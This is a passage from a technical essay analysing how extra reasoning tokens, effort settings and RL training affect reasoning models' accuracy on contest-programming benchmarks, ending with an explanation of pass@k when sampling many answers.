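However, some of the harm does seem to come from the text itself. When Feng and colleagues removed the failed attempts from traces that had led to wrong answers, accuracy improved substantially. They concluded that a failed attempt biases later reasoning even after the model has abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports a related problem, in which R1 found the correct solution, then wrongly rejected it while checking and gave a different answer.

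Neither finding means that a larger reasoning budget is harmful. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* warns against reading its results as evidence against test-time scaling. If a problem needs at least 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model limited to 5,000 would never solve it, even if traces of 30,000 tokens usually fail.

### Designs that would answer the question

The cheapest repair is to rank answers within each problem, as Zeng and colleagues did, which requires no new data if the researchers have kept the individual answers. A regression with problem fixed effects uses the actual token counts instead of ranks:

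log-odds(correct) = αᵢ + β · log₂(tokens)

Here αᵢ is a constant for each problem i that accounts for how hard the problem is for the model. The coefficient β describes how the odds of success change with each doubling of tokens among answers to the same problem. If the odds rise and then fall as answers get longer, a single β can't capture this, so the regression needs a curve or separate length groups.

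Both methods can use only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In the ICPC data, o4-mini solved 64 of the 146 problems at least once, so the other 82 provide no information about β. DeepSeek-R1 solved 21. Five attempts per problem are too few when the problems are this hard, and fifty attempts at each of a smaller set of problems with mixed results would be more useful.

Researchers have to set the thinking budget themselves to find out what extra thinking does. Before each attempt, they can randomly assign a token limit (for example, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000) or an effort setting. They then compare pass rates by assigned budget, not by tokens used, and count every attempt, including any that run out of tokens. Because they draw the budget at random before the model starts, it cannot depend on the problem or on how the attempt goes. Running every problem at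 every budget is better still, because the pass rates then cover the same problems.

Twist and colleagues set limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens on every coding task and forced the model to answer whenever it reached the limit. For most models, average accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off.

### What bucketing is still good for

Length can help predict whether an answer is right even if it doesn't affect correctness. In *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025), researchers sampled several answers to each problem and picked the shortest. This matched or beat self-consistency, a common method that takes the most frequent answer, with less computation. Whether shorter or longer answers are more likely to be right needs checking for each model and type of problem, since OpenAI selected o3's longest answers instead.

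Bucketing is also the right way to decide where to cut answers off. A limit of 30,000 tokens leaves shorter answers unchanged and loses only the successes beyond that point. If 10% of a model's answers are longer than 30,000 tokens and 2% of those are correct, the limit lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, regardless of why the long answers fail. Ballon and colleagues recommend such limits mainly for weaker reasoning models, because the stronger ones in their study still gave many correct answers at high token counts.

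## Experiments that switch thinking on or raise its budget

Some experiments run the same model on the same problems with thinking off and then on, or at medium and then high effort. This avoids the biases of sorting finished answers by length. In two such comparisons on contest problems, every model solved more problems with the larger budget. Results on other kinds of tasks are mixed, and a few models did much worse at a higher setting.

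### Six models at two settings

In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models on 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025. Only 12 of the problems come from the IOI. The others come from 13 national and regional olympiads, some about as hard as the IOI and some much easier.

Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and only the best one counted. The headline pass rates are therefore pass@8 and aren't comparable with the pass@1 figures from *Humanity's Last Code Exam*. The rule is defensible, since IOI contestants also keep their best results, but it magnifies gains on problems a model rarely solves and hides gains on those it often solves. If more thinking raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rises from 34% to 57%. On an easier problem, where the chance per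 attempt rises from 50% to 80%, pass@8 would barely change because it was already 99.6%.

Six of the models appear in the main results at two settings. Four are Qwen3 models from Alibaba, whose thinking mode the user can turn off. The other two are OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which have low, medium and high effort levels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, a developer sets the level with one sentence in the system message, the instructions that a model reads before the user's question.

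| Model | Change in setting | Pass@8 | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | thinking off → on | 4.47% → 13.61% | 15 → 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off → on | 4.04% → 19.05% | 17 → 31 |
| Qwen3-30B | thinking off → on | 6.99% → 23.18% | 17 → 37 |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking off → on | 8.78% → 27.70% | 25 → 42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | medium → high effort | 42.80% → 52.81% | 54 → 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medium → high effort | 47.78% → 60.14% | 60 → 73 |

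The human percentile is the model's average rank among the people who took the same contests. Turning on thinking at least tripled the pass rate of every Qwen3 model. Both GPT-OSS models were already thinking at medium effort, and raising the effort added 10 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

These differences are too large to be chance. Zou and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort with five different prompts, and its pass rate stayed between 45.7% and 47.3%. Memorized solutions are less of a worry than in a comparison between models, because both settings use the same weights and problems.

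The 52.81% pass rate for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort may be slightly too high. Weighting its pass rates on easy, medium and hard problems by the number of problems of each kind gives about 51%. The percentages by topic also suggest that some problems are missing from the high-effort results. On data structures, for example, the high-effort score is consistent with 36 of 71 problems solved, while the low-effort score is consistent with 20 of 81. If the model failed or never finished the missing problems, the gain from medium to high effort is closer to 8 points than 10.

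Switching thinking on or raising the effort level changes more than the length of the reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists variable-effort training as part of the models' post-training, so a request for high effort produces whatever behavior the model learned for that level. A developer may also have trained the thinking mode harder on contest problems than the non-thinking mode. The experiments therefore measure the effect of changing the setting, and the extra tokens may account for only part of the gain.

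### Which problems the extra thinking solved

Turning thinking on helped Qwen3-32B mostly on easy problems (the easiest third of an olympiad collection), where its pass@8 rose from 21% to 68%. It rose from 0.7% to 6.3% on medium-difficulty problems and from 4.3% to 6.8% on hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B already solved 87% of the easy problems at medium effort, and high effort added only 5 points. High effort raised its pass rate more on medium-difficulty problems, from 33% to 55%, and on hard ones, from 20% to 31%.

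The two models' results fit the idea that each problem needs some minimum amount of reasoning. A larger budget lets a model solve problems just beyond its current reach, which are easy problems for a weak model and harder ones for a strong model. But the 100% ceiling explains part of the pattern, since a score of 87% cannot rise by 22 points. GPT-OSS-120B's gains differ less across difficulty levels when measured as odds of success, which rose by a factor of 1.7 on easy problems, 2.4 on medium and 1.8 on hard.

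Zou and colleagues also sorted the contests into four divisions by difficulty. The hardest division is slightly harder on average than the IOI problems in the collection, so it is the best guide to how effort works at that level. With high effort, GPT-OSS-120B rose from the 54th human percentile to the 69th in this division, a larger gain than in either of the two easiest divisions. The smaller model slipped from the 48th percentile to the 47th, but its estimated Codeforces rating for the division rose from 1501 to 1763, so it is unclear whether high effort improved its performance.

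The breakdown by topic also includes low effort, so there are three effort levels to compare for the same model. The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Topic | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 64% | 71% |
| Implementation | 62% | 64% | 72% |
| Sorting | 38% | 60% | 82% |
| Data structures | 28% | 45% | 63% |
| Dynamic programming | 17% | 36% | 47% |
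| Segment trees | 15% | 36% | 51% |

Extra effort helped little on implementation problems, which mostly require careful coding of a procedure that the problem statement describes. It helped much more on dynamic programming, in which a program builds its answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem, and on segment trees, which store a list so that a program can quickly look up facts about any stretch of it. Both require the contestant to design something before writing any code. The dip in mathematics amounts to a single problem out of 14.

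Reasoning effort also mattered more than model size. Averaged over 15 topics, GPT-OSS-20B scored about 30% at low effort and 55% at high effort, while the 120B model scored 35% at low effort. For the same comparison, Zou and colleagues report average relative improvements of 113% from more reasoning and 18% from more parameters. Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a topic that starts at 13% can easily triple and because of the problems that seem to be missing from the high-effort figures. Effort would still have the larger effect after correcting for both.

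### One attempt at a time

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence for single attempts. It collects 322 interactive problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, the IOI and the ICPC. In an interactive problem, the program does not receive all its input at the start. It has to send queries to the judge's program, often with a strict limit on their number, and work out the answer from the replies.

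Li and colleagues drew ten answers per problem and reported true pass@1. Three models ran with reasoning both on and off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.8% | 33.2% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 9.6% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0% → 0% |

So the benefit does not depend on taking the best of eight. A single answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was also more likely to be right than the best of five without it, which reached 26.2%. This comparison of two ways to use more compute is incomplete because the results do not include the number of tokens each used.

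Qwen3-14B solved none of the hard problems in any of its ten attempts, with or without reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps but cannot make up for a weak base model. Their data fit this conclusion, but they tested only one reasoning setting for each model, and Qwen3-14B might have solved a few of the problems with a larger budget.

Reasoning reduced both wrong answers and protocol violations in DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that it improved the model's algorithms as well as its ability to follow the rules of the interaction. Wrong answers made up 61% of the model's failures without reasoning and 65% with it, while the share of protocol violations fell from 17% to 13%.

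### Gains per doubling

Testing a model with thinking on and off gives two points, which can show that thinking helps but not the shape of the curve. Zou and colleagues also plotted pass rates against average tokens for three reasoning models at different budgets. Pass rates rose with tokens for all three, and GPT-OSS-120B reached the highest pass rates with the fewest tokens.

LiveOIBench reports average token counts only as points on a chart, so b, the change in pass rate per doubling of tokens, is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12.4 points per doubling if high effort used twice as many tokens as medium, or 6.2 if it used four times as many.

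GPT-OSS-120B's average score across the 15 topics rose from 35% at low effort to 46% at medium and 60% at high. The gain from medium to high was at least as large as the gain from low to medium, so there is no sign of a plateau at the highest setting. Whether the curve had begun to flatten depends on how many times the amount of reasoning doubled in each step.

Effort comparisons on other tasks report token counts and include newer models. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning, and one part has 200 questions that each ask for a sequence of six events. GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 472 reasoning tokens at low effort, 1,218 at medium and 3,287 at high, and its first answers were completely correct 59.5%, 67.0% and 73.0% of the time. Its score rose by 5.5 points per doubling of tokens from low to medium effort and by 4.2 from medium to high. With 200 questions, each score has a standard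 error of a little over 3 points, so the results fit a log-linear trend about as well as a gently flattening one.

Tasks that involve more than a single program can use far more tokens. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building or extending games inside Claude Code, a coding tool that lets a model edit files and run programs. The model completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. Its average reasoning tokens rose from 37,699 to 138,232 to 189,210.

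The first step gained about 13.6 points per doubling, and the second gained nothing. A difference of one task is well within chance, and the second step was less than half a doubling, so this is weak evidence for a plateau. Maximum effort still had the best partial scores, passing the highest share of individual checks at all three of the benchmark's priority levels. Similarly, more thinking on an IOI problem can earn another subtask but not full marks.

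### Comparing models instead of settings

Zou and colleagues also plotted all their models on one chart of average tokens against human percentile. Like the comparison of o3-mini with o4-mini, the chart compares models that differ in skill as well as answer length, so it can't be read as a scaling curve. Reasoning models used more tokens and ranked higher than non-thinking ones, but GPT-5 had the best result, the 82nd percentile, with fewer than 20,000 tokens per answer, and several models used more tokens and ranked lower.

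The non-thinking models wrote between about 400 and 1,000 tokens on average, a little over one doubling, yet they ranged from the 13th percentile to the 36th. Most of that difference must come from the models themselves, so a trend line through them would overstate what a user could gain by asking any one of them to write twice as much.

A comparison across models can make more reasoning look harmful even where it helps. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests how models operate a computer when other agents interfere. Across ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens per round tended to pass fewer tasks (rank correlation −0.70). But when the researchers raised the effort setting from low to high for each model, five of the ten improved significantly, four did not change and one got worse.

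Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard covers three years of IOI problems. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 100%, but Gemini used about 8.2 million tokens per test and GPT-6 Astra used under one million. Claude Sonnet 5 used 38 million and scored 45%. These totals come from models working as agents, writing and testing code over many steps. The leaderboard has only one row per model, so it can be used to compare the models' efficiency but not to measure what any of them would gain from more effort.

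### What the longer traces contain

Zou and colleagues studied what GPT-OSS-120B does with a larger budget by splitting its traces into segments of about 5,000 tokens and having a model count eight kinds of behavior in each. They combined the eight into five groups: analysis (reasoning about the algorithm and its running time), planning (restating the problem and setting subgoals), exploration (backtracking or recognizing a dead end), implementation (sketching code), and verification (trying the method on test cases).

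| GPT-OSS-120B traces | Analysis | Planning | Exploration | Implementation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 48.8% | 26.8% | 9.9% | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| High effort | 53.6% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 15.3% | 3.3% |
| High effort, easy problems | 49.5% | 24.4% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| High effort, hard problems | 56.7% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| High effort, correct answers | 53.1% | 20.5% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
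| High effort, wrong answers | 55.3% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 1.9% |

At high effort, the model devoted a larger share of its trace to analysis, implementation and verification, and about the same share to exploration. Zou and colleagues think the model uses the extra budget to work on an approach in depth and avoids "underthinking", which means switching approaches too often. Across the models they compared, exploration took up about 24% of the traces of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model, compared with 10% for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. They suggest that stronger models devote less of their reasoning to detours and more to focused analysis.

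These are shares of labeled steps, however, and the traces get longer at higher effort. If a high-effort trace contains three times as many labeled steps as a medium-effort one, a steady share of 9% still means nearly three times as many dead ends and changes of direction. The model may well be both exploring more and analyzing each idea more thoroughly.

The difference in exploration between correct and wrong answers is also hard to interpret. Exploration made up 6.1% of the traces behind correct answers and 11.8% of those behind wrong ones, almost exactly the same gap as between easy and hard problems. Wrong answers come mostly from harder problems, so difficulty alone could produce both gaps. The comparison by Feng and colleagues is better evidence that exploration does some harm, because it held the question constant.

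Another limitation is that GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models being compared, also assigned the labels. It might detect its own changes of direction more or less readily than another model's, and either bias would distort the comparison with DeepSeek and Qwen.

### When a higher setting lowers the score

The clearest losses come from two of Google's smaller models, on tasks other than contest programming. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of tasks at low effort and 3.0% at high effort. The 95% interval for the drop is 7.7 to 13.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers traced the loss to repetitive reasoning loops, like those Muennighoff and colleagues saw when they forced s1 to continue for too long. The loops used up steps, and the model reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. Contest problems have no such step limit, but contestants have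 limited time and models have limited tokens, and loops waste those too.

In *CaveBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of fully correct first answers rose from 14.0% at low effort to 20.5% at medium, then fell to 6.0% at high. Its traces were only 9% longer on average at high effort than at medium (5,773 tokens against 5,280). Length alone seems unlikely to have caused so large a fall, although an average can hide a group of runaway or truncated traces. This drop is a good reason to test an effort setting before relying on it, but it is weak evidence about whether longer reasoning is harmful in general. GPT-6.1 Sol improved with each increase in effort on the same questions.

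Evidence that more reasoning lowers scores in contest programming is weaker. In the forum post *Test GPT-OSS-120B on livecodebench*, a user who ran the model on 315 contest problems reported scores of 60 at low effort, 69 at medium and 61 at high. The post also quotes scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis of 70.1 at low effort and 87.8 at high, which are about 10 and 27 points above the user's. A fault that mainly damages long traces, such as a wrong sampling setting or a problem with the serving software, would produce this pattern, so the post is better evidence that a test can easily go wrong than that more reasoning lowers the model's scores.

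Limits on cost or length can also make high effort look harmful. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort settings on several tasks, including software repair, where the benchmark counts a successful run as a failure if it cost more than $5. Under such a rule, a model can solve more tasks at a higher setting and still receive a lower score. The rule is sensible for measuring value for money, but it makes the score a poor test of whether thinking longer helps a model reach the answer.

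A model with a token limit may never write its program. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often produced no solution when it predicted that it would run out of reasoning time, and the judge recorded a compilation error. More recently, Vals AI reported that Claude Sonnet 5 used its entire output budget of 128,000 tokens on reasoning before writing any code on 13 of 18 IOI problems. Vals AI's system lets a model continue after such a cutoff, but a simpler test would have given it zero on all 13. This difference matters for any comparison of effort settings because higher settings produce longer traces, which reach the limit more often.

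### Nearing the top of a test

A mathematics study shows how truncation and a ceiling can work together. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B at all three effort levels and measured pass@80 at 72.58% for low effort, 91.94% for medium and 93.55% for high. These percentages fit 45, 57 and 58 problems out of 62, so high effort solved only one more problem than medium.

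The gains appear to flatten sharply, but high effort could add at most five problems. Pass@80 gives a model credit for problems it solves very rarely, so it cannot show whether high effort made success more common on the other 57. High effort might have raised pass@1 considerably, or lowered it.

At high effort, 16% of answers hit the token limit, so pass@1 can be at most 84% if all of these count as failures. Pass@80 mostly doesn't reflect this problem, because only one of the 80 attempts has to finish and be correct. Raising the effort level under a fixed token limit therefore measures the combined effect of more reasoning and more truncation. Separating the two would require rerunning the truncated attempts with a higher limit to see how many succeed.

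Hariri and colleagues point out that a benchmark can show scaling only if its problems are suitably difficult, because the curve stays flat when problems are too easy or when correct answers are hardly ever within reach. LiveOIBench was suitably difficult for GPT-OSS-120B, which had a pass@8 of 48% at medium effort. The IOI problems are now too easy for the strongest models. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score 100% at one setting, so a higher setting cannot raise their scores. An experiment could still lower their budgets to find where their scores begin to fall.

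## How accuracy and trace length grow together during training

A model's reasoning traces can grow longer during training, and accuracy often rises at the same time. When researchers at ByteDance plotted accuracy against trace length for a model learning to solve contest problems, the points fell near a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The line looks like a test-time scaling law, but each point is a different version of the model, rather than one finished model run at different effort settings. The gains could therefore come from longer reasoning, better skills, or both.

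### Learning from test results

Developers train reasoning models on contest problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and a reward marks the attempts worth repeating. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a small batch.
2. A judge runs each program on the problem's tests.
3. Programs that pass every test earn a reward, and the others earn nothing or a penalty.
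4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the answers that did better than average for their problem, and less likely to write the rest.

Nous Research trained *NousCoder-14B*, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and −1 for producing a wrong output, running longer than 15 seconds, or using more than 4 GB of memory.

The comparison in the last step uses a quantity called the advantage, which in its simplest form is

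advantage = reward − average reward for the same problem

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and 8 of 32 programs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nous Research found that its starting model, Qwen3-14B, already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems on every attempt. As the model improves, the problems it solves only some of the time, and can therefore learn from, tend to be harder ones.

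### Why traces get longer

The reward depends only on the final program, but training reinforces the whole answer, including the trace. If the model passes more often when it tries an idea on a small case or checks the running time before coding, training makes those habits more common, which lengthens the trace. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's R1 paper, which reported "a steady increase in thinking time" during training. DeepSeek attributed the increase to the training itself, since no one had told the model to write more.

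However, traces do not always grow. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median answer length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training. Perhaps a model that already writes long traces has more to gain from removing unnecessary text.

Some of the growth in trace length is also unproductive. Nous Research found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones throughout training and lengthened faster. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while its wrong answers grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the length limit. The reward penalized length only in correct answers, so it did not discourage long wrong ones.

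One suspected cause of longer wrong answers is a training formula that spreads an answer's penalty over all its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less. Nous Research tried two formulas that weight tokens equally, but wrong answers still lengthened. The remaining failures may come from hard problems on which the model keeps searching until it reaches its token limit.

Developers can also control length through the reward. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used a different length penalty and context window for each reasoning mode. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it put an effort number from 1 to 100 in the prompt and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each reasoning token, up to a cap. The penalty per token shrinks exponentially as the effort number rises and applies to both correct and wrong answers.

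### The ByteDance training runs

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tracked accuracy and trace length across several training runs. They trained Seed-OSS-36B-Base, an open 36-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 6,000 worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems from websites such as Codeforces. At each reinforcement learning step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and any answer longer than 90,000 tokens counted as a failure.

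To measure progress, they used *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from another ByteDance team. It has 456 problems from contests held between January 2024 and May 2025, with 380 from the ICPC and similar university contests and 76 from olympiads. The team also gathered more than 30,000 programs by human contestants, and 67 experts added test cases until the tests accepted every correct program in the collection and rejected every incorrect one. Thorough tests help in tracking a model during training, because weak ones could let it gain points with incorrect programs.

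AetherCode includes regional and national contests, so many of its problems are easier than those of the IOI or the ICPC World Finals. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, o4-mini at high effort solved 35.5% of the problems overall, including 65.3% of the easy ones and 8.0% of the hard ones. The ByteDance model had similar overall scores at the end of its training. Zhang and colleagues do not report its scores by difficulty, and much of the gain during training may have come from the easier problems.

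As training progressed, the model's traces lengthened, and its accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of their average length. The same kind of line fitted the team's other training configurations. They do not state its slope in the text, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. The training curve starts at about 20,000 tokens, the model solved about 20% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and the basic run reached about 33% at 70,000 tokens. If the 20% score belongs to the 20,000-token starting point, then

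b = (33 − 20) / log₂(70,000 / 20,000) ≈ 13 / 1.8 ≈ 7 points per doubling

A starting length of 15,000 tokens would give about 6 points instead, and 30,000 would give about 11.

The run covers less than two doublings, so it is again hard to tell a log-linear trend from a linear one. Halfway along the logarithmic axis, a linear trend would give a score only about 2 points lower than a log-linear one, which is about one standard error when each of the 456 problems is answered once.

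The team calls the trend an "empirical regularity of our training setup rather than a universal law". They use it mainly to compare training methods early, by fitting a line to the first few checkpoints (saved versions of the model) instead of waiting for each run to finish.

### Random length limits

Under a fixed limit of 90,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the full reward at 89,999 tokens and nothing at 90,001. The model has no reason to shorten an answer until it is too long, and then it loses everything. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with one drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000. The average reward is then

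expected reward = score × P(limit ≥ length)

where the score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns the full reward up to 60,000 tokens, half at 75,000, and nothing at 90,000. The team chose 60,000 because most correct answers already fit within it. Wrong answers earn zero at any length, so the model can still search for a long time on problems it has not solved.

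Random limits also let the model learn from some problems that it always solves. When all 32 answers are correct and under 90,000 tokens, a fixed limit gives them all the same reward. With random limits, answers longer than 60,000 tokens earn less on average, which encourages the model to solve the problem in fewer tokens.

The new reward produced a steeper line, but the line can steepen without the model solving more problems. If random limits had cut the basic run's final average from 70,000 tokens to 60,000 and left its accuracy at 33%, the estimated slope would have risen from 7.2 to 8.2 points per doubling. Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit as better accuracy for a given number of tokens, which could mean either the same final score with fewer tokens or a higher final score.

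### Learning to judge programs first

The team's other change was to train the model to judge programs before training it to write them. They showed it a problem and a candidate program, and it reasoned for about 10,000 tokens before deciding whether the program was correct. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The 160,000 candidates came from earlier training runs, and the team had labeled each one by running the tests.

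The model accepted about 96% of the correct programs from the start, but it also accepted too many wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 89% over this training.

Practice at judging also improved the programs the model wrote. Before any reinforcement learning on writing programs, the share of AetherCode problems it solved in one attempt rose from 20% to about 26%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the versions from before and after the judging training each solved between 57% and 59% of the problems at least once. The model seems to have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, perhaps by catching more of its own mistakes, without learning to solve many new ones.

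The run that began with judging kept its advantage through the next stage. With a limit of 90,000 tokens, the basic run plateaued at about 33% accuracy once its answers averaged about 70,000 tokens, while the run that began with judging reached about 38% at a similar length. When the team raised the latter run's limit to 120,000 tokens, its accuracy kept improving along the same trend, and its average answer length eventually passed 100,000 tokens.

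The comparison has a weakness because the judging stage added more training as well as a different kind. The model also read many candidate programs, some of them correct, and may have learned useful methods from them. A baseline run with the same amount of extra practice at writing programs would show how much of the gain came from learning to judge.

### Longer traces or better skills

Later checkpoints in a training run have had more training and also produce longer traces, so the log-linear trend cannot show how accuracy would change if a single checkpoint reasoned for longer. Problem difficulty is a similar confounder when researchers group finished answers by length.

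The two ByteDance runs used nearly the same number of tokens, but their accuracy differed by five points, or about 23 of the 456 problems. Length alone therefore does not determine accuracy. At 7 points per doubling of trace length, the basic run would have needed traces of about 113,000 tokens to catch up.

Results with many attempts also suggest that training improved the model's skills. After both stages of training, the model solved about 73% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Earlier versions, which had not yet practiced writing programs by reinforcement learning, solved at most 59%. The final model also solved more problems at every total token budget the team tested. Longer answers therefore cannot explain the whole difference, since the earlier versions could use the same number of tokens by making more attempts.

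Length probably contributed to the plateau too. The basic run's answers averaged 70,000 tokens, close to the limit of 90,000. If its correct answers averaged 50,000, its wrong answers must have averaged about 80,000, and many would have been cut off. This could explain the plateau, especially since the run that began with judging kept improving when its limit rose. But the team report a higher limit only for that run, so the basic run may have stopped improving for another reason.

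A better test would give an early and a late checkpoint the same token budgets. If the late checkpoint were no better than the early one at 20,000 tokens, most of its advantage would depend on longer reasoning. If it still scored much higher, training would have improved how well it used each token. But cutting off its answers would be unfair, because a model that usually writes 70,000 tokens may not start writing its program by 20,000. The model would first need training at several budgets.

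DeepSeek similarly trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties and context windows, then combined them into one model with several modes. According to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page, the larger V4-Pro has a Codeforces rating of 2919 in its High mode and 3206 in its Max mode. That gap would put Max ahead of High in about 84% of contests. DeepSeek chose how strongly to penalize length, so the longer traces were not just a side effect of the model practicing on problems. But Max also had its own training and a prompt telling it to be thorough, and either could account for part of the gain.

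### Testing beyond the training length

Nous Research ran a simpler test that gave the same trained model two different token limits. It trained Qwen3-14B for four days on 48 Nvidia B200 chips, first with a limit of 32,768 tokens and then with 40,960. It then tested the finished model at 40,960 and 81,920 tokens, using a method called YaRN to extend the context window. The test set was 454 LiveCodeBench problems, which are generally much easier than IOI problems.

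The table compares three versions, each trained with a different formula, with the original model.

| Model | Pass@1, 40,960 tokens | Pass@1, 81,920 tokens | Pass@8, 40,960 tokens | Pass@8, 81,920 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 60.79% | 60.79% | 75.11% | 75.11% |
| Trained with DAPO | 63.35% | 67.87% | 79.52% | 78.41% |
| Trained with GSPO | 63.13% | 66.26% | 78.19% | 78.63% |
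| Trained with GSPO+ | 63.06% | 66.52% | 77.53% | 79.07% |

Doubling the limit on trace length raised pass@1 by 3 to 4.5 points in every trained version. Training improved the best version by only 2.6 points at the original limit, and doubling the limit added another 4.5, so most of its reported 7-point improvement came from the longer limit.

Pass@8 rose slightly for two versions and fell for the best one. So the higher length limit mainly helped the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, probably by letting it finish answers that the lower limit would have cut off.

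Nous thinks the model could use the extra tokens because Nous ignored overlong answers in training. Zhang and colleagues counted such answers as failures, which teaches a model to finish within the limit. The table cannot confirm this explanation. Its scores for the original model, Qwen3-14B, are identical at both limits to a hundredth of a point, which suggests that Nous copied them instead of running the test again. If Qwen3-14B would also have improved at 81,920 tokens, the training method may have had little to do with the gain.

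### The cost of longer traces

If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time trace length doubles, further doubling should keep raising it. Zhang and colleagues stopped because of the computation required for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. With full attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a trace of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention, or 200 million for 20,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length.

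When answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the 10,000 training problems would take 625 steps, or 104 days. Doubling the answer length would increase the time per step to 8 to 16 hours, depending on how much of the computation is attention, and would raise accuracy by perhaps 7 points. The team instead turned to a system that spreads its tokens over many shorter rounds of writing, checking and correction.

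Newer models need much less computation and memory for long traces. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the quadratic growth of attention's computation with context length as a basic constraint on test-time scaling. V4 compresses its record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, attends only to the parts that seem relevant. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for that record.

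*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* comes closer to removing the quadratic growth in computation. Its computation per token increases by only a quarter between 4,000 tokens of context and one million, so producing 256 times as many tokens would take at most about 320 times as much computation. With full attention, the number of comparisons would grow about 65,000-fold.

Other developers are making similar changes. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists models with selective attention from MiniMax, Qwen and LongCat. Adopting selective attention may not require a new model. *SPLA* (2026) converted models that had started with full attention, and their reasoning scores held steady or improved.

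Even with more efficient attention, a model still writes one token at a time, so a few very long answers can hold up a whole training step. DeepSeek avoids this by starting new answers while the long ones are still running, but short answers then finish first and dominate the early batches, which can teach the model to be too brief. DeepSeek discards some of these early answers to limit the effect.

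DeepSeek has also trained V4.1-Flash with contexts of up to a million tokens, and its scores kept rising on very long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The context in these tasks holds files and tool output as well as reasoning. A contest problem fits on a page or two, so the model's own reasoning would have to fill almost all of a million-token context. The gains on agent tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning at that length would help on contest problems.

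## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

Making many separate attempts at a problem avoids the main drawback of very long traces, because no single attempt has to hold a million tokens in context. The more programs a model writes, the more likely it is that at least one is correct. But contests limit submissions, so success also depends on how well the system chooses which programs to submit.

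### How pass@k rises and levels off

If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Pass@k is the chance that they don't all fail, averaged over the problems:

pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose each attempt by a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in one third of the set, a 2% chance in another third, and no chance in the rest.

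| Attempts per problem | 50% problems | 2% problems | 0% problems | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 0% | 39% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 0% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

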